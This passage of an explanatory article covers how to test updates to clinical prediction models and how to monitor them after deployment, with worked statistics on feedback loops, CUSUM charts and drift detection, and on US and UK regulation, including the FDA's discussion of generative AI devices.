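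An AUC of 0.24 is far worse than guessing. It arises because nearly everyone with a high score is treated and saved, leaving mostly low-scoring patients among the recorded events. No real treatment works that well, so this is an extreme case, but it shows that a hospital could abandon a model because successfully treating the patients it flagged had lowered its AUC.

Conversely, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients and still have a good AUC after deployment. The paper also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment isn't useful for treatment decisions. If the risk at each score is the same as before, acting on the scores hasn't prevented anything. A rule requiring an update to keep its AUC and calibration in live use could therefore reject the most useful version.

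### Withholding alerts at random

The most direct remedy is to hide the alerts for a random sample of patients and test both versions on those patients. Feng and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on quality improvement, consider this the best approach statistically. Liley and colleagues suggest also retraining the model on such a group, though the maker would need to keep the training and test patients separate.

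Withholding alerts for a test can harm many patients. Suppose the test needs 252 patients who would deteriorate without an alert, as in the paired test with a five-point margin. If the live model has 80% sensitivity, it would have flagged about 202 of them. If treatment prevents deterioration in half of those patients, withholding their alerts causes about 101 additional deteriorations.

A hospital could reduce this harm by withholding the live model's alerts only for patients the candidate doesn't flag. If two equally sensitive versions disagreed on 8% of the 252 patients, the live model alone would flag about ten of them, and withholding those alerts would cause about five additional deteriorations. The maker still couldn't count everyone who would have deteriorated without treatment, because treatment would prevent deterioration in some patients whom both versions flag. But using the recorded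 total instead would overstate any loss of sensitivity, which is safer than understating it.

Whether it is ethical to withhold an alert depends mainly on how much is already known about it. During a first rollout, nobody may know whether the alert helps, and many patients would go without it anyway, so a hospital could choose at random which wards receive it first. Withholding an alert also seems acceptable when the event is mild, such as nausea after surgery, or when staff can treat only some of the flagged patients.

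Withholding an alert is much harder to justify when the alert has been shown to save lives. The sepsis warning system TREWS, for example, has been linked to fewer hospital deaths and less organ failure. Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding becomes harder to justify as staff come to rely on a model, because the alert becomes part of standard care and patients without it may get less attention. Feng and colleagues note that hospital quality improvement usually allows only minor variations on standard care, so a hospital would probably need to treat withholding as research and have an ethics board review it.

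Leaving a model untested is also risky. If drift has made a sepsis alert useless, patients receive antibiotics they don't need. A reasonable compromise might be to withhold only the alerts on which the versions disagree, exclude the patients with the highest scores, and stop if harm exceeds a preset limit. The maker would then have no direct evidence about the excluded patients.

### Adjusting for treatment

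A developer can instead add treatment as an input to the model. But doctors usually treat the sickest patients, so the model may learn that treatment is a sign of high risk. Ansari and colleagues warn that its predictions could then be even further from the recorded outcomes.

They propose estimating how many events the model prevented and adding them back. They first estimate how much the treatment lowers risk among the patients who receive it, then compare its total effect before and after the hospital introduced the model. The corrected sensitivity, written with counts of patients, is

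1 − (events without an alert) / (recorded events + prevented events)

In the ward example, this is 1 − 20 / (60 + 40), or 80%. The result would be 75% if the hospital wrongly estimated that treatment had prevented 20 events, and 83% if it estimated 60. These errors are as large as the margins in many tests of updates.

To compare the live model with a candidate, the maker also has to know how many of the 40 prevented events the candidate had flagged. In the example it had flagged 30, so its corrected sensitivity is (50 + 30) / 100, or 80%. An estimate of the treatment's average effect may not be enough to work out how many it had flagged, because treatment could help some kinds of patients more than others.

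Ansari and colleagues tested their method on a million simulated patients. When the model raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected estimate of sensitivity was off by about 40% of the true value, while the corrected estimate was close to it. But the simulated doctors never based treatment on signs of illness that were missing from the model's data, and real doctors routinely do. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient, whereas many ward models update their scores throughout a stay.

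Monitoring whether fewer patients deteriorate gives only weak evidence about an update, though it would let a hospital avoid these calculations. The deterioration rate may stay the same because staff ignore good alerts, or fall because flu season has ended.

### Testing on patients the model did not affect

Another option is to use only the patients whom staff left untreated, since treatment can't have changed their outcomes. Most of them have low scores, so an ordinary AUC or error rate calculated from this group would be misleading. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that analysts can still use this group to detect changes in calibration if they compare patients with the same score and one of two conditions holds.

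The simpler condition is that, among patients with the same score, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. If 40 untreated patients scored 0.4, about 16 should deteriorate. The other condition allows doctors to treat the sicker patients more often, as long as they do so to the same extent over time. Perhaps only 12 of the 40 untreated patients then deteriorate. That 30% understates the risk for everyone with this score, but if it later rises to 40%, the ten-point increase is real.

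Both conditions can fail as clinicians gain experience with a model. For example, clinicians' use of TREWS depended on their earlier interactions with it. If clinicians come to trust a model so much that they treat nearly everyone with a high score, few untreated patients remain at the scores that matter most. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, too much trust could delay detection of a decline in the model's performance.

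The researchers also applied the method to a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the method raised an alarm about the unchanged calculator, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. An alarm shows that performance has changed but, as Ansari and colleagues note, the method doesn't estimate the size of the change. A maker therefore can't use it to show that an update's loss is within a non-inferiority margin.

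Hospitals that haven't yet installed the model offer a cleaner comparison. The maker can run both versions on these hospitals' records without withholding an alert from anyone. The hospitals have to resemble those already using the model, and fewer uninstalled sites will remain as the product spreads.

### Deciding what to measure

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares six monitoring designs for a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. After seeing the score, a clinician can schedule a follow-up appointment five days after discharge or send the patient home without one. Each design combines one of three performance requirements with one of two data sources.

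The first requirement, and the easiest to interpret, is that the positive and negative predictive values stay above set limits for each treatment option. The second sets similar limits for each subgroup. The third and strictest is that the predicted risks aren't too extreme for any kind of patient. Monitoring the third requirement can reveal problems sooner, but an alarm may concern a very small group or a fault that was there from the start.

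The data can come from ordinary care or from a trial that randomly assigns patients to follow-up or no follow-up. With data from ordinary care, the hospital has to adjust for the reasons clinicians chose each option. A trial removes that problem without hiding the score, but some patients miss out on an appointment that a clinician would have given them. Randomizing appointments is easier to defend than randomizing antibiotics for sepsis, so the best design will differ between models.

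### When the problem is small

Treatment can't change a diagnosis that was already true when the model made its prediction. If a stroke model finds a blocked artery and a surgeon then removes the clot, the original scan still shows the blockage, and a panel can confirm it months later. The same is true of a model that looks for cancer on a mammogram, if a biopsy determines whether cancer is present. Vaid and colleagues therefore consider diagnostic models immune to this kind of outcome error, though alerts from these models can still distort the data for models that predict later patient outcomes.

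In the FDA's patient-monitor example, experts can check the original software's alarms against the stored signals. But the version that predicts instability gives staff time to prevent it, so the same records would no longer be a fair test.

Diagnostic models have a related problem, called verification bias, if their results decide who gets the definitive test. Suppose 100 women have breast cancer. The live model flags 80, and biopsies confirm all of them. It misses 20, and doctors find only five of those in other ways. The records therefore show 85 cancers, and the live model appears to have caught 94% of cancers rather than 80%.

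A candidate that flags 60 of the 80, plus all 20 that the live model missed, also has a true sensitivity of 80%. But only five of those 20 are in the records, so it appears to catch 65 of 85, or 76%. Here the bias favors the live model, so a good update would probably fail. The maker can reduce this bias by arranging further tests for women flagged only by the candidate and for a random sample of women flagged by neither version. Following all the women for several years would also reveal many of the missing cancers, without a biopsy for everyone.

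## Surveillance between updates

A model that passed its test before release can get worse later because of drift. Surveillance means checking the model regularly while it is in use to detect this decline. It can also catch a bad update that passed its test by luck.

### Inputs, outputs and performance

A hospital can monitor a model's inputs, outputs or performance. For the stroke alert, the inputs are the scans, and a hospital might track their sharpness, the patients' ages and the share of scans from each scanner. The outputs are the scores and alerts. To measure performance, the hospital also needs the correct diagnoses, which may take days or months to arrive. Inputs and outputs are available immediately, so hospitals may be tempted to monitor them instead of performance.

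But a change in the inputs can be harmless. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 reached a three-site hospital system in Ontario. A drift detector that tracked both the images and the model's outputs signaled a change during the first wave, after some delay. The model's average AUC across the 14 conditions it detects stayed fairly stable.

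Performance can also fall while the scans and scores look the same, as when neurologists start to count blockages in smaller arteries. If the broader definition adds 20 patients to the original 100 and the model catches only four of those 20, its sensitivity drops from 90% to 78%.

A model's performance can also decline with little change in its outputs. In the first stroke example, with 1,000 patients, the model raised an alert on 18% of scans. If its sensitivity fell to 80%, that figure would drop to 17%. A hospital that scans 100 patients a week would see one fewer alert each week, too small a change to notice.

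Watching inputs and outputs works much better for sudden technical faults. After a change of image format, the kidney model flagged every infant, which any monitor of its alert rate would have detected within days. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a chest X-ray study from October 2026, covers the harder case in which one monitor signals a change, another does not, and the hospital has to decide what to do. A hospital can reasonably treat a change in the inputs as a reason to measure performance, rather than as proof that the model has failed.

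### How a CUSUM chart works

Even an unchanged model may miss three strokes one week and none the next. Feng and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on quality improvement, call this common-cause variation and contrast it with special-cause variation, which comes from an unexpected change in the system, such as a new treatment guideline. Hospitals have long used control charts, which plot a statistic over time, to tell the two apart. Staff investigate when the statistic crosses a limit.

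The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart suits lasting declines because it adds up evidence from many patients. To set one up for the stroke alert, the hospital chooses the sensitivity it expects, say 90%, and a fall it wants to detect, say to 80%. Each confirmed positive then gets a score, which is the natural logarithm of how much more likely the result would be at 80% sensitivity than at 90%:

- For a missed stroke, the score is ln(0.20 / 0.10) = +0.69.
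- For a detected stroke, the score is ln(0.80 / 0.90) = −0.12.

The hospital starts at zero and adds the score of each new confirmed positive. If the total would drop below zero, the hospital resets it to zero. Without this rule, a good year would leave a negative total that could hide a later decline.

Suppose the model detects the first stroke, misses the second, detects the next three and misses the sixth. The total after each stroke is 0, 0.69, 0.58, 0.46, 0.34 and 1.03. When the true sensitivity is 90%, the scores average −0.037, so the total keeps returning to zero. If it drops to 80%, they average +0.044, and the total gradually climbs until it reaches the limit and the hospital investigates.

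The limit determines how often there are false alarms. If the hospital sets it at ln(1,000), or about 6.9, false alarms will come on average no more than once per 1,000 confirmed positives. Ten missed strokes in a row would be enough to reach this limit. The average number of confirmed positives between the fall and the alarm is approximately

ln(1,000) / (0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9)) = 6.91 / 0.0444 ≈ 156

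A network that treats 500 people with blocked arteries a year has about ten confirmed positives a week, so the alarm would come roughly 16 weeks after sensitivity fell. By then the model would have missed about 16 more strokes than at its old sensitivity.

This approximation divides the limit by the average increase per patient, as if the total rose steadily from zero. The result is a cautious planning figure, mainly because a limit of ln(1,000) is stricter than necessary. A more exact calculation gives only about one false alarm per 30,000 confirmed positives at that limit.

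A hospital can therefore use a lower limit, which is easier to calculate with whole-number scores. If each missed stroke adds 6 points and each detected stroke subtracts 1, a limit of 31 points gives a false alarm about once per 1,000 confirmed positives. The chart then detects the fall after an average of about 63 confirmed positives, or six weeks in the network.

### Delay and false alarms

The table shows how the delay depends on the false alarms a hospital will accept. The weeks assume ten confirmed positives a week.

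| Confirmed positives per false alarm | Delay by the simple formula | Delay with a calculated limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 104 positives (10 weeks) | 23 positives (2 weeks) |
| 1,000 | 156 positives (16 weeks) | 63 positives (6 weeks) |
| 10,000 | 207 positives (21 weeks) | about 110 positives (11 weeks) |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds 40 to 50 confirmed positives to the delay. At one false alarm per 100 positives, staff would investigate a healthy model about every ten weeks and might soon stop taking alarms seriously. At one per 1,000, they would do so about every two years, which seems tolerable for one model. But a hospital with ten such charts would get a false alarm about every ten weeks.

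The size of the fall matters even more. By the simple formula, with false alarms at one per 1,000, a chart designed to detect a fall from 90% to 70% needs about 45 confirmed positives. Detecting a fall to 85% takes about 565, which the network would need more than a year to collect. An update that loses five points could therefore be in use for a year before surveillance detected the loss, so surveillance is a weak substitute for testing the update first.

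The same formula shows why alert rates are a poor substitute for sensitivity. Detecting a fall in the alert rate from 18% to 17% would take about 20,000 scans, even if the hospital accepted a false alarm every 1,000 scans. The sensitivity chart needs only about 1,560 scans to collect its 156 confirmed positives.

A sensitivity chart works only if the hospital finds the strokes that the model missed. If specialists check only the scans with alerts, every confirmed stroke will be one the model detected, and the chart's total will stay at zero. The hospital also has to know the model's normal sensitivity, and patients with similar scans shouldn't arrive in clusters. For a model that predicts a preventable event, successful treatment can look like a loss of sensitivity.

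### Drift detection on hospital records

Detecting drift in a model's inputs also takes a lot of data. Kore and colleagues tested a drift detector by artificially changing the mix of patients. With 4,000 X-rays in each group, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients aged 65 or over had to reach 30% before it was detected. They couldn't explain the difference. When they raised the share of men instead, 4,000 images were enough to detect a 40% increase, while 500 images never gave a significant result. A small radiology provider may take months to perform 4,000 chest X-rays.

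Kore and colleagues also found that average performance can conceal changes for individual conditions. When they altered how many patients came from each hospital site, the model's overall scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual conditions were more likely to change. The model may therefore have performed worse on some conditions during the pandemic even though its AUC stayed stable.

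*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate the use of a model that predicts death in the hospital within two weeks. The study's detector checked for changes in the model's outputs, so it needed no diagnoses.

The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage. At another hospital, doctors changed how many BNP and D-dimer blood tests they ordered, and the detector found a shift after each change. The AUC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change, and by 0.16 for patients with digestive diseases after the D-dimer change. A hospital that watched only for new equipment could have missed both changes.

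Detecting a shift also depended on the length of the time window. A comparison of the whole pandemic period with earlier data showed no overall shift, but 14-day windows showed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

Subasri and colleagues report that retraining the model whenever the detector found drift raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it unchanged. That figure is hard to believe, because even if the retrained model had been perfect, the unchanged one would have had an AUC of at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. But the model's AUC was between 0.75 and 0.87 in the patient groups for which they give figures. Their evidence that ordering habits can harm a model is more convincing than their estimate of the gain from retraining.

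### Monitoring as a series of tests

Hospitals often check their models by hand and at irregular intervals. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should instead use formal tests with known error rates. In the proposed scheme, a hospital first tests whether its patient data have changed since the model went into use. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ. If it has, the hospital looks for the patients most affected, collects more diagnoses for them and recalibrates the model.

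They write the performance test as

- H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ
- H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

where M₀ is the performance before the model went into use and M₁ is the current performance. H₀ is the assumption that the hospital keeps unless the data contradict it. A simpler version of the test checks only whether current performance has fallen below a fixed minimum, such as the 80% sensitivity that regulators often require of stroke software.

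This approach improves on occasional spot checks because staff have to decide in advance how large a decline matters, and they know how often the test will raise a false alarm. Dolin and colleagues also compare it with three alternatives. Continual learning adapts quickly, but it needs frequent diagnoses. Bayesian change-point detection estimates when something changed, but not which patients it affected. Methods based on conformal prediction, which track how uncertain the model's predictions are, often react only after performance has dropped.

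Unlike a non-inferiority test, this test starts from the assumption that the model is fine, so a model that has got worse can pass because there are too few cases. Suppose the stroke model's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%, and the hospital tolerates a drop of up to five points. With 20 confirmed positives and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test has about a 9% chance of detecting the problem.

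Passing this test can't demonstrate that performance has lasted, although Dolin and colleagues describe it as useful for that purpose. A hospital that wants proof would have to reverse the hypotheses, run a non-inferiority test, and collect as many cases as that test requires. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that the shortage of diagnoses is an open problem. Their suggestions include substituting billing codes or laboratory results for diagnoses and choosing the most informative cases to label.

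Repeated testing also causes false alarms to accumulate. A hospital that runs a new test every week at a 5% error rate will get one about every 20 weeks. Dolin and colleagues point to anytime-valid methods for hospitals with many monitors, though their own scheme compares two fixed periods.

A 2024 scoping review by Muralidharan and colleagues covered 692 AI devices and found that the FDA's public documents for 9.0% of them, about 62 devices, contained a prospective study for postmarket surveillance. The review has been cited to show how rare monitoring is, with the finding given as only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA having a surveillance plan, but a prospective study is narrower than a plan. A maker could also monitor its product without mentioning it in those documents, and a maker that promised a study may never have finished it. The figure is good evidence that the public can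 rarely find out about monitoring, but it doesn't show how many makers do it.

### Why incident reports miss a gradual decline

Makers have duties after release whether or not they have a surveillance plan. In the United States, they must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Hillis, Visser and colleagues (2024) point out in *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* that this kind of surveillance covers malfunctions and injuries, not whether performance has held up. European rules require makers to carry out clinical follow-up on their devices, but let them adjust how thorough it is to the risk.

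A gradual decline in performance produces few reports because each error looks normal. A stroke model with 90% sensitivity misses one stroke in ten. If it starts to miss two in ten, a doctor who notices a miss cannot tell whether it is one of the expected ones or one of the extra ones. Only someone who counts both the missed and the detected strokes can see the change.

The reports that do arrive are often of little use. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined MAUDE reports on AI devices authorized from 2010 through 2023 and found much of the information missing, vague or misleading. The reports also left out what the study describes as the main risks of AI, such as training data that don't represent the patients.

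Lin and colleagues found that 5.2% of cleared AI devices had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled. These rates are lower than for other devices cleared through the 510(k) route. AI devices may be safer, or their faults may be caught less often. A missed stroke is harder to trace to software than a broken implant is to its maker, and a recall depends on someone finding the fault.

Better premarket evidence might prevent some recalls. Tinglong Dai, who led a study of recalled AI devices, said the "vast majority" of them had not undergone clinical trials, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. But most AI devices reach the market without a clinical trial, so the lack of trials among recalled devices doesn't show that trials would have prevented the recalls.

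Under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can order a maker to collect and analyze data on a marketed device. But the agency has said that this authority is limited and that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much, according to *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), a report from the Paragon Institute, a think tank. The report also cites Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, as saying the agency can't oversee AI after release on its own.

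### Hospital units and the British rules

Much of the work therefore falls to hospitals, which have the patients and the diagnoses. Feng and colleagues propose that each hospital set up an AI quality unit with clinicians, statisticians and IT staff. Some of its work would be simple, such as subscribing to the hospital's mailing lists to hear about a new treatment policy before it affects a model.

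After an alarm, the unit would have to find the cause, because the remedy depends on it. Feng and colleagues suggest a fishbone diagram, a standard quality improvement tool that groups possible causes into branches, such as changes in the patients, the equipment or the outcome. If new scanner software has altered the images, for example, the hospital could restore the old settings and may not need to retrain the model. If the alarm comes soon after a model update, staff can run the previous version on the same patients to see whether it does better.

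In Great Britain, makers have had stronger duties since June 2025, when new regulations on postmarket surveillance took effect. A maker must run a surveillance system in proportion to the device's risk, and it must monitor performance and analyze feedback for as long as the device is in use. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Practical guidance to Post-market surveillance of Artificial Intelligence tools*, a draft for radiology and cancer departments, advises hospitals to ask suppliers for a copy of their surveillance plan. (The draft gives October 2024 as the start date of these rules.)

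The college wants each department to name a person responsible for surveillance and keep a list of its AI tools. Separate British rules already require such a list for software that helps interpret X-rays, CT scans and other images made with ionizing radiation. The list has to include each tool's current version and the year that version was installed, so a department can check whether a change in results followed an update.

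According to the draft, departments should monitor how staff use the AI, whether it processes every scan promptly, and whether it still detects disease accurately. They should compare its results with pathology or patient outcomes where possible, and watch it especially closely after any change to the model, a scanner or the software that processes images.

One of the college's examples is an audit of software that looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. In the simplest version, staff review the X-rays the AI flagged and calculate how many flags were correct. This is quick, but it can't reveal a loss of sensitivity, because staff never look at the cases the AI missed. In a fuller version, they compare the AI's findings with radiologists' reports and examine the discrepancies. They do this before the software goes live, while it runs in shadow mode, and again afterwards.

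The draft also describes a failure that no sensitivity chart would have caught. An emergency department used AI to move abnormal head scans to the top of the reading list. A child with bleeding in the brain waited several hours for a report because the software wasn't approved for children and didn't prioritize the scan. The radiographer had noticed the bleeding but assumed the AI would flag it. The department kept the software for adults and began moving all children's head scans to the top of the list. Incident reports are useful for problems like this, where one case is enough to show what went wrong.

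### American programs

The FDA has no comparable system yet. On September 30, 2025, it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in practice, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports. The FDA said the request built on a November 2024 meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee. The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* also describes an agency research program on detecting changes in inputs, monitoring outputs and finding out why performance changes.

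Another government program, PRECISE-AI, aims to automate some of this work. It is run by the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds medical technology, and supports tools that monitor AI devices and maintain their performance. Healthcare IT News' *HHS to fund AI-enabled medical device maintenance tools* reports that the agency sees the lack of automatic monitoring as a central problem. Automation could reduce the cost of tracking inputs and outputs, but a person or another system would still have to establish the correct diagnoses.

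The most concrete step came on December 3, 2026, when ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that works on patient safety, announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had already discussed the contract at a conference in November, where he said ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop a way of measuring devices over time, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He didn't give a timetable, the contract's value or the names of any hospitals.

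Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that ECRI will recruit hospitals for an advisory group through March 2027, analyze 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. If the 12 months begin after recruitment ends, full results won't appear before the spring of 2028. Yesil calls the project a nationwide, real-time system, but Schabacker described a more modest framework that hospitals would help build.

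ECRI has also begun accepting reports about AI through its network for reporting device problems. It surveyed 124 people, mostly hospital staff in charge of quality, safety or risk. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small, and respondents most often encountered tools that write notes from conversations, so the survey is weak evidence about diagnostic devices. But if a third of the people responsible for safety can't tell whether they have seen an error, voluntary reports will miss many.

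### Who pays, and what a small hospital can do

Nobody has settled who should pay for surveillance. The American Hospital Association responded to the FDA's request with its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), which, according to the trade magazine 24x7, asked the agency to focus on higher-risk devices and address the shortage of money and infrastructure. Makers earn money from the product and often serve many hospitals, so it seems fair for them to pay for most of the analysis. But they depend on hospitals for the diagnoses, and a maker that pays for its own monitoring has little reason to look hard for problems.

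A hospital's surveillance costs depend mainly on how much extra reading it has to do. Suppose a hospital scans 100 patients a week for suspected stroke and ten have a blocked artery. If specialists reread every scan at three minutes each, that takes five hours a week. But radiologists already report on each scan, so specialists can check only the scans where the model disagrees with the report, plus a random sample of the others. If the reports are correct and the model has 90% sensitivity and specificity, it disagrees on about ten scans, with one missed blockage and nine false alarms. Checking those takes half an hour, plus the time for the random sample.

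A small hospital has a harder time detecting a decline because it has fewer patients. If it scans 500 people a month and 2% have a blocked artery, it gets ten confirmed positives a month. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would take about 16 months by the simple formula, or about six months with a calculated limit.

Pooling helps if the same fault affects every hospital, as a bad update would. Twenty such hospitals would together collect 156 confirmed positives in less than a month. But pooling can hide a local fault. If a new scanner lowers the model's sensitivity to 80% at only one of the 20 hospitals, pooled sensitivity falls from 90% to 89.5%, and the chart is unlikely to detect the drop for years. A small hospital therefore needs both a shared chart for sensitivity and its own checks for technical faults.

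Those local checks can take little work. Staff can count how many scans the software receives each week, how many it fails to process and how many alerts it raises. They can also run a fixed set of old scans through the model after every update or change of equipment. If the outputs for those scans change, the software has changed, even if the supplier didn't mention it. The old scans can't show how the model handles images from a new scanner, so the hospital would also need to check some new ones.

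A hospital can negotiate for the rest when it buys the software. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests asking whether the supplier provides performance reports, how it announces updates, whether it retests the model afterwards, and whether it collects incidents from all its customers. A small hospital has little bargaining power alone, but several could insist on the same terms. British departments can use the college's registry of AI tools to find others with the same product.

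Finally, somebody has to act on an alarm. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a 2025 interview study, describes the absence of clear responsibility for this work. Schabacker advises hospitals to decide, before they install a tool, who has the authority to intervene. Health Data Management notes that this means naming the people who can override the tool for one patient, suspend it for a whole unit and approve its return to use. Detecting a problem with a stroke alert on Friday does little good if nobody can suspend the alert on Saturday night.

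## Generative AI: less proof before release in return for monitoring

In August 2026 the FDA asked the public whether it should accept less evidence before the release of devices that use generative AI if makers monitor them more afterwards. Generative AI produces new content such as text or images, and includes the language models behind chatbots. Most of the AI devices the FDA has authorized don't use it, according to MedTech Dive.

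### What generative AI changes

A chatbot might ask patients about their symptoms and advise them whether to go to the emergency department. It has to handle whatever patients type, including questions its maker never expected, and its advice depends on the whole conversation. A stroke alert, by contrast, receives one kind of scan and returns one score.

A clinical chatbot has no single sensitivity to test. Its maker could measure how often it sends patients with heart attacks to the hospital, but the result wouldn't show whether the chatbot recognizes sepsis or gives the right dose of a painkiller. An update may improve one of these abilities and worsen another.

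A chatbot can also give different advice to two patients who type the same thing, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. If the chatbot gives the right advice about a particular case of chest pain 95% of the time, a maker that tests that case ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing no wrong answers.

Many makers will also build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company supplies. The maker adds instructions, medical sources and safety filters. If the supplier changes the foundation model, the chatbot may give different advice. This is an update that the chatbot's maker didn't choose and may not know about.

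### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA raised these problems on August 18, 2026, in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which includes 26 questions for the public. The paper sets no policy and isn't guidance, even in draft, and the FDA states that it doesn't set out what evidence makers should submit. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, warns that formal policy could be months or years away, as it was after the 2019 discussion paper.

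The FDA suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The least independent software only provides information, such as a risk score for heart disease. Software at the next level gives instructions, at the third it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest it acts alone.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples of risk. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising a patient with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a doctor is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without one. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make firm advice less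 directive. A chatbot that sends everyone to the emergency department also does harm, so the FDA would count both unnecessary referrals and missed emergencies as errors.

The framework doesn't yet specify how much evidence a maker should collect. Covington points out that the FDA hasn't linked the parts of the grid to particular tests or to the three existing classes of device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It worries that a small difference in how a maker describes its product could greatly change the requirements, so makers would design around the boundaries.

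### Benchmarks, clinical tests and sample sizes

Before release, a device would go through benchmarking and then clinical confirmation. The FDA calls this a competency-based approach because it resembles the way doctors take exams and then practice under supervision.

Benchmarking means running the finished device, with all its instructions and filters, on a large set of test cases without involving patients. The FDA lists ten things to measure, including whether the device recognizes emergencies, stays within its intended task, expresses uncertainty, calculates doses correctly and gives consistent answers when a question is repeated or reworded. Public benchmarks are a poor choice if their questions were in the foundation model's training data. The people who grade the answers should be independent of both the device maker and the model supplier, and the FDA would apply the same rule to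 a language model used for grading.

Clinical confirmation could take five forms, in rising order of rigor:

- a test on stored inputs from real patients
- shadow deployment
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- clinicians' judgments of the device's answers in real cases
- a prospective clinical study, possibly randomized

Some devices might not need a prospective study. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA wants advice on how makers should choose among these methods and justify their choice. The Chamber asks for examples of when shadow deployment would be enough.

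The FDA also asks which endpoints makers should use and how many cases they need. Many clinical questions have no single correct answer, so the agency suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a clinician panel or with a median clinician. The median is a lenient standard for patients who would otherwise see a specialist, and perhaps a generous one for those who would otherwise see nobody.

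One workable endpoint for an update is the rate of serious errors, meaning advice that a panel thinks could cause serious harm. The paired-test formula is much the same as for missed strokes. Suppose the old and new versions each make a serious error in 2% of conversations, and in 2% of conversations exactly one of them does. The maker then needs about 1,570 conversations to rule out a rise of one percentage point. Even that margin is wide, since such a rise would mean 50% more serious errors.

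Every conversation counts toward the total, including those with healthy people, so the maker doesn't have to wait for cases of a rare disease. But clinicians have to read far more than they would to check a yes-or-no alert, and the two versions may ask different questions. To keep the comparison fair, the maker could have both versions talk to the same actors playing the same cases.

### When the supplier changes the model

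The FDA is considering three kinds of monitoring after release. The maker could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* notes that monitoring may also have to cover the underlying foundation model.

The device maker remains responsible for evaluating the finished product, whoever changes it. The FDA asks how makers should detect a supplier's changes, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. A contract could require the supplier to keep a version fixed and announce its replacement. One technical check, which Innolitics proposed to the FDA in October 2024, is to repeat a performance test every night.

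Suppose the chatbot's maker reruns 500 stored cases each night and counts how often the advice changes between "go to the emergency department" and "stay home". Because the answers vary even when the supplier has altered nothing, perhaps 15 change on an ordinary night. If 40 change, the supplier has almost certainly altered something. But if an alteration affects only pregnant patients, and only five of the 500 cases involve pregnancy, it can add at most five changes, which the maker could easily miss. Running a separate set of cases for each group that matters would work better.

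For planned changes, the FDA is considering requirements ranging from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorization before release, with PCCPs as one option. A maker can't describe a supplier's next model in advance, but its PCCP could specify the test that any new model must pass. This works only if the old model stays available during the test. If the supplier gives three months' notice before withdrawing the old model and the test takes six months, the maker must either release a version that hasn't passed or switch the chatbot off.

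The FDA also suggests a voluntary master file, in which the supplier gives the agency confidential information that device makers can cite with permission. It could cover the origin of the training data, known failures in healthcare and a commitment to announce updates. That commitment would probably help device makers most, since they can't test a change they don't know about. The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. A supplier that earns most of its money outside medicine may also have little reason to keep an old model running for one device maker.

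### The proposed exchange

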